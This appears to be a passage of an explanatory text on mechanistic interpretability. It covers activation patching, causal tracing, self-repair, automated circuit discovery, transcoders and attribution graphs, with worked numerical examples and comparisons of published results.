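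Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used this kind of patching to map how three models choose the language and content of a translation. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as from Hindi into English and from Kashmiri into English. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. The patch could carry the meaning of the sentence or just a general signal to write English. To distinguish these possibilities, they repeated the experiment with the state from an unrelated sentence, with the average state from all good runs, and with the average difference between good and bad runs.

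| First layer with a clear effect | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen 3.5 9B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, patching in the state from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English just as well as patching in the state from the matching sentence. From layer 17 on, the matching state worked better. The same shift occurred on multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching in the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the state from an unrelated question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

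The effects behind the last row are much weaker. Patching changed Norwegian Nynorsk into Swedish in at most 12% of cases, and Ukrainian into Russian in at most 8%. Qian and Scherrer call the first stage a default to English. The activations patched in for that stage came from translations into English, so the patches show that the state at that depth can switch the output to English, but not that the model starts from English when asked for another language.

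They also tried to cause the switch with SAE features. In Gemma, patching whole states produced English in 76 to 97% of outputs, but adding or removing a few hand-checked language features at the same layers left the share at 0 to 5%. So the features that best describe a language at a layer may play little part in determining which language the model outputs.

Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that layer maps show what information is available at the patched position and can affect the output, not necessarily where the model computes it. Gemma may compute a sentence's content at its own tokens, well below layer 17, and attention may only move it to the last token at layer 17. A patch that has no effect doesn't show that the information is absent, because other positions may carry it.

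### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Causal tracing, developed by Meng and colleagues, applies activation patching to a model's recall of facts. GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the clean activations at one token, usually over several neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns. Meng and colleagues used the average results to choose an early layer for ROME, a technique that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

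If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best where tracing gives the strongest effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

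An edit can leave the stored fact in place and succeed by writing something that outweighs it, even from a layer that played no part in storing it. The test also gave tracing little variation to predict, because edits to every layer tried except the last had an average success of over 96%. Hase and colleagues also designed a version of editing that resembles tracing, where the edit has to restore the true answer despite noise on the subject. In that version, tracing results were related to editing success, though the choice of layer still predicted success far better. So causal tracing may correctly identify which states carry a fact and still be of little use for deciding which weights to change.

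*Weight Patching* (2026) looks for the source of a behaviour directly in the weights, by comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it. Its findings concern the difference between the two, so they don't cover everything in the base model that the behaviour depends on.

### Self-repair

After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads began copying "Mary" to the output, and one of the negative name movers switched to supporting the right answer. Someone who had run only this ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

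Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

This is called self-repair. To measure it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, without counting its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5 as long as nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3:

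$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Researchers found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some of the compensation for a removed head comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the remaining contributions count for slightly more. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if rescaling increases this by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling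 makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider this figure rough.

Another cause is that later neurons often partly cancel what a head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.

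In these two cases, no component has taken over the lost head's job. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablated model may be in a state that no text would produce, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. The backup heads, by contrast, began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers read at earlier layers. They seem to respond to the same signal as the name movers, but normally the name movers have already acted on it.

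To avoid being misled by self-repair, researchers can compare a head's direct effect with the result of ablating it. They can also remove whole groups of similar heads and search for replacements, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. Rushing and Nanda recommend against setting outputs to zero, since this changes the stream's length the most. They also suggest keeping the rescaling factor fixed during an ablation, or patching paths instead of whole components. They think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair doesn't hide them. This reasoning applies to typical heads but not to the name movers, where the repair was almost complete.

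### Automated circuit discovery

Finding a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching, and testing every connection separately requires a forward pass for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of all connections in one forward and one backward pass. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, give the score for the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

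$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the derivative measures how the task result $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in the input of $v$ on the clean prompt.

This estimate fails when the response isn't linear. Suppose the result equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 above that. If $x$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching would lower the result by 1, but the derivative at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the derivative over points between 0 and 3. The derivative is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 3, so its average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the correct value. A slower method, ACDC, needs no derivatives. It tests connections by removing them one at a time, and leaves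 out those whose removal hardly changes the result.

Mueller and colleagues compared such methods on GPT-2 small and three newer models. They built circuits of ten sizes with each method and computed each circuit's faithfulness. Faithfulness is the recovery score from above, with the circuit in place of the patched run and a fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 has the same logit difference as the model. The benchmark's circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The table also includes the entry that scored best on IOI in a 2025 competition on the same benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). In this entry, Nikankin and colleagues kept only connections that consistently help or consistently hurt across resamples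 of the data.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Consistent connections only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

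Automated methods do very well on IOI but less well on harder tasks, and the competition entry was much worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen even though it measures the effect of every connection without approximation. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it, but they also see a deeper problem in testing one connection at a time. The results may not predict what happens when many connections are missing together, and self-repair is a clear example.

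A low CMD is also weak evidence that a method's small circuits are faithful, and those are the ones a person could hope to understand. Circuits with up to 5% of the connections cover only a twentieth of the range of sizes, so a method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.4 up to that size and 1 beyond it would still score about 0.03.

Another of the benchmark's measures is average faithfulness, for which higher values count as better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, an ensemble of four methods scored highest at 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. But a value above 1 means that, on average, the circuits' outputs favor the right answer more strongly than the model's do. Leaving the negative name movers out of a circuit would raise its score but make it a worse description of the model.

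Faithfulness scores can favour the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method on four tasks, including IOI. In 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts (or, on one task, was correct less often). They attribute this partly to the ablation, which changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement values. Restoring selected original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent cases.

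The ablation method also matters a great deal. Geng and colleagues made circuits for a year-comparison task by altering a known one. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, 4.4% of circuit pairs were ranked wrongly, compared with 53.4% when they used zeros. However, their standard for the better circuit has a similar weakness, because they measured agreement with the model while the rest of the network ran on activations from other prompts.

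Testing of discovery algorithms remains narrow: Seth and colleagues' toolkit offers thirteen, but they have tried seven of them only on GPT-2 and the IOI task. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), finding the relevant components is increasingly automatic, while explaining what they do still largely requires human analysis. An algorithm may identify head 9.9 as important for IOI without showing that it copies names. To show this, Wang and colleagues took the state of each name token after the first layer, passed it through the head's value and output matrices and checked which words ranked highest. For each name mover, the name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Graphs whose nodes are features rather than whole heads are meant to make this step easier,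 because each feature can have its own description.

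## How does circuit tracing connect features into a chain of causes?

Each connection in a graph of features needs a number for how much one feature contributed to another. Features at different layers have MLPs between them, and a feature's effect through an MLP depends on what else is active on the same text.

### Why SAE features cannot be joined through an MLP

Suppose an SAE before an MLP has a feature for Dallas, and an SAE after it has a feature for Texas. One neuron in the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$, and its output raises the Texas feature. The Dallas feature adds 1 to $x$. If nothing else adds to $x$, the neuron outputs 0 and the Dallas feature has no effect on the Texas feature. If other features have added 2, the Dallas feature raises $x$ from 2 to 3 and the neuron's output from 0 to 1. So the same connection can have a strength of 0 on one text and 1 on another. In a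 real MLP, a feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

Patching or derivatives can still measure the connection on a single text, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that this doesn't show how the features interact on other texts. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text, but not whether English surnames also activate that later feature or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure, but that figure doesn't describe the connection on any particular text.

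Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wide sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input. Its encoder and decoder have the same equations as those of an SAE. With $x$ for the MLP's input, $a$ for the list of feature strengths and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ for the transcoder's output, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

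An SAE reproduces the vector it reads, whereas a transcoder reproduces what the MLP makes of that vector, so it can do the MLP's job. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own ReLU. Between the output of one feature and the input of a later one at the same position, there is a direct path that consists only of addition and multiplication. Along this path, feature $i$ contributes

$$a_i\,(f_i \cdot r_j)$$

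to the input of feature $j$. The strength $a_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product of decoder and encoder directions, the entry $M_{ji}$ from earlier, is the same for every text. Between SAEs, this product misses the work of the MLPs, but with transcoders that work shows up in the graph as further features.

Dunefsky and colleagues also used the weights to calculate which tokens directly activate a feature, as Liu and Deng later did for SAEs. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond mainly to Polish surnames.

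Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features. But the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

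### Features that write to many layers

A transcoder for a single MLP is called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). One PLT per layer is enough to build a graph, but the graph tends to contain long chains of nearly identical features. In many models, the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth, so information from an earlier layer has less and less effect after rescaling unless later layers amplify it. If six MLPs in a row amplify "Copenhagen", PLTs will find six Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

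Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to avoid this. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ for the prediction of that layer's MLP output,

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

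JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a layer-1 feature with strength 2 writes along (1, 0) to layer 1 and along (0, 1) to layer 2, and a layer-2 feature with strength 1 writes along (1, 1) to layer 2. The predicted MLP outputs are then (2, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3) at layer 2.

The loss adds up the errors at all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

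$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Its value is 0.46 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3, so strengthening an already strong feature barely increases the penalty. This should reduce the shrinkage that a penalty on total strength causes in SAEs.

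Unlike the crosscoder loss, the penalty treats all the vectors a feature writes as one long vector, so training should favour features that write to several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The research model's largest CLT had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest CLT averaged 235 active features per token, with an error of about 21.7%.

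### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and its attention layers unchanged. Small errors build up over a forward pass, because a wrong MLP output at one layer changes the next layer's input, and the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of tests. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out easy tokens, where agreement would probably be higher. Still, a replacement model that disagrees with the original about half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular output.

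For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in two ways. First, it uses the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and keeps them fixed. Second, at every layer and token position, it adds the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$$

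All activations and logits then match the original model's exactly. This isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because they would match even if it had learned nothing and the error terms supplied the whole MLP output. A more useful measure is how much of the computation runs through features and how much through error terms.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

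### How to calculate an edge

For one prompt and one output token, an attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, since the graph contains no explanation of where they come from.

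The weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input. For two CLT features,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (f_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J^{\,\ell \to \ell_t}\,r_t$$

The sum covers every layer $\ell$ before the target's layer $\ell_t$ where the source writes. The source writes the vector $f_s^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J^{\,\ell \to \ell_t}$ combines all the routes from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. The stream changes a vector only by the fixed rescaling. A head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices. This matrix, unlike the one in the Jacobian lens, applies to a single prompt and leaves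 out the MLPs, whose effects appear as other features.

For a made-up example, suppose a "Texas" feature with strength 4 writes to the outputs of layers 8, 9 and 10. A "say Austin" feature at the same position reads the stream at layer 11. If the three vectors have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 with its encoder direction and no heads are involved, $w$ is 0.5 and the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. The feature has two other inputs:

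| Source | Strength | $w$ | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |

The total input is 3.5, of which 3.0 (86%) comes from features. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active with a strength of 3.5.

If the "Texas" feature were active at an earlier token, an attention head would have to carry it to the later one. With an attention weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.6 after applying the head's matrices, that route would add 0.3 to $w$. Edges can also be negative. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football".

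### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that matter most to the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, "say Austin" gets shares of 0.57 from "Texas", 0.29 from "say a capital" and 0.14 from the error node. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. A node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths, which follows from the matrix of shares $N$:

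$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the logit of "Austin" gets all its input from the feature "say Austin", which gets 57% of its input from "Texas", which in turn gets 75% of its input from the token "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the output through this chain is then 1 × 0.57 × 0.75 ≈ 0.43.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score (explained below) of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27, with a score of 0.58.

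Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into supernodes. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. All three help produce the D, so they can form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping with clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in published case studies therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices.

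### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin.

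The graph contained both the two-step route and a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features both contributed to "say Austin" features, which raised the logit of "Austin".

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They set each group of features in turn to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence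 with something other than a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" gave a matching graph with California in place of Texas. While Haiku processed the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps sometimes required a stronger intervention when the new features didn't represent a US state.

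The swap is good evidence that the Texas features influence which capital Haiku names. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic, because changing a feature has to affect the features that take its output as direct input. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider effects on the model's answers the most important evidence. They also chose their published cases from the successes, and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

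A graph can also show several parallel chains. For "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Haiku that computed the last digit and others that estimated the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a "6 + 9" feature, which activated features for sums ending in 5. On the other paths, features for approximate values activated a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths produced the answer 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98.

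### How much of the computation a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's quality in three ways. They illustrate each with a pair of graphs for the 18-layer model, one built from a CLT with 10 million features and one from PLTs with 10 million in total.

| Measure | Example prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | An analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
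| Completeness score | A sentence ending in "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | The same sentence | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each of these figures comes from a single prompt. Over a larger set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change they made. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

Average path length is the average number of edges on the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by each path's influence. Shorter paths have fewer steps to interpret. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph had Copenhagen features only at layer 1. The original model may still go through the steps that a CLT leaves out, so a short path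 isn't necessarily accurate.

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

In the example above, suppose "Texas" gets the remaining quarter of its input from an error node, and "say a capital" gets all its input from the token "capital".

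| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Austin" | 1 (by definition) | 1 |
| "say Austin" | 1 | 0.86 |
| "Texas" | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| "say a capital" | 0.29 | 1 |

The weighted average of the last column gives a completeness score of 0.90. The replacement score is the sum of the two tokens' influence, 0.43 for "Dallas" and 0.29 for "capital", or about 0.71. The remaining 0.29 of the influence comes from the two error nodes.

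The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node got 80% of its input from features or tokens, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 41% after four. This may explain why the CLT and PLT graphs can have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Neither score measures whether people understand the features or whether the original model takes the same steps.

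This improvement requires more decoder weights, because a CLT needs a separate set for every pair of source and target layers. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its CLT needs 153 sets, compared with 17 for PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found that with the same amount of training compute, CLTs were still better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take roughly 3,844 hours.

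### Connections that apply to every prompt

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but part of each edge weight comes from fixed weights. For two features at the same position, the direct route through the residual stream has the weight

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} f_s^{\,\ell},\; r_t \Big\rangle$$

on every prompt, apart from the rescaling. In the "Texas" example, $V$ is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. In principle, a map of these weights would show how features interact in general.

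In practice, such a map contains many misleading connections. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them by chance even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

They therefore adjust each weight by how strongly the source tends to be active when the target is:

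$$V_{st}^{\text{adj}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Suppose two sources each have a weight of 0.5. If the first has strength 4 whenever the target is active, its adjusted weight is 2.0. If the second is never active together with the target, its adjusted weight is 0. With this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the correction also hides some of the strongest inhibitory connections, because a feature that always stops the target from becoming active is never active together with it and so gets an adjusted weight of 0.

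Restricting the map to a narrow task also makes it easier to interpret. Most connections among features active on two-digit additions were interpretable. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

### Open tools and replications

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits in open models. According to Anthropic, two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed an open-source library for this, and Decode Research built it into the Neuronpedia website. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. It needs only one prompt, whereas earlier methods required a dataset and a measure of success for each task. The PyPI page for a later version of *circuit-tracer*, published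 from a copy of the original project, lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

In August 2025, Lin announced a joint study by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode (*Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*). In the study, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B also had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Some of the original researchers took part, so the study isn't fully independent, but EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own software.

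Goodfire used a CLT on GPT-2 to study the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be completed with a number above 11. Some features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and they promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the first year. One feature promoted even numbers after an odd number, which doesn't help with this task. The graph showed a mixture of rough rules, which differs somewhat from how earlier work had described the mechanism.

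The joint study also found that, on GPT-2 small, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse. Bringing the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's didn't necessarily make its computation easier to trace. In one test, further training reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

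In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues released *CLT-Forge*, software that covers the whole process, from training a CLT to exploring its graphs. They trained a CLT with about one million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 to 4 terabytes. Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source software to train CLTs for a model of this size, but the 2025 study had already reported results from CLTs on the same model, and EleutherAI had released training code.

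Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 in the example from the 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that Draye and colleagues' CLTs are better. One of their example prompts is 'The opposite of "large" is', which is probably easier to trace than ordinary text.

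CLT-Forge still keeps attention patterns fixed. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in the graphs.

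## Can a traced circuit show the wrong steps?

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original. Two programs can give the same outputs by different methods. To sort a list, one program might keep swapping neighbouring items until everything is in order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. A description of the first program's steps would be wrong about the second.

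Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation uses the same intermediate steps as the model, not just the same outputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where different algorithms can produce the same result, and says he underestimated the problem when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so any readable set of features that reconstructs the activation is a valid description. A transcoder also implies how the model computed its result, and that can be false even when the reconstruction is perfect.

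*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same objection to circuit tracing, that matching outputs tests only behaviour and can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike in every test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes computational faithfulness, where a circuit matches the model's behaviour, from algorithmic faithfulness, where it also follows the model's algorithm. Computational faithfulness doesn't guarantee algorithmic faithfulness, and researchers have no unified framework for measuring the latter. The faithfulness scores described earlier for automatically discovered circuits measure only behaviour.

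### Testing graphs with perturbations

The error terms make a local replacement model match the original model exactly on the prompt it was built for. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. The approximation matches the curve at that point but may diverge from it elsewhere. The researchers therefore disturb both models and check whether the models respond in the same way.

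In the first test, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, measured how much later features changed in the original model, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all pairs in the right order. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse. A feature's influence through all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edges or its strength did.

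A second test compared how the internal states of the original and replacement models changed after a perturbation at a single token. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the perturbation changes the original model's state by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6), both changes have length 1 but point about 37 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

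These errors compound over the following layers. The predicted direction of the response gets worse gradually, but its predicted size can become completely wrong, and larger dictionaries predict size less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause this, since the original model recomputes them after a perturbation and the local replacement model doesn't. Their graphs predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later but much less well many layers later, so a long chain of causes needs more checking than a single edge.

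The steering experiments in the case studies are a weaker test of the graphs than they may appear. Researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried intervening at several layers, and used the one with the largest effect. These experiments don't test the graphs' much finer predictions about how each feature affects every other feature.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders (PLTs) found a long chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced with features at layer 1. The CLT graph is also more robust, because a missing feature in the middle of a PLT chain can disconnect the later features from their source.

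But the PLT graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a feature for Denmark, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If the original model works this way, suppressing the Denmark features partway through should also weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers, which a reader of the CLT graph wouldn't expect. Ameisen and colleagues consider the CLT graph unfaithful here only to the extent that the original model contains the same exchange, which the PLT graph alone can't establish.

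### A two-step circuit with a known answer

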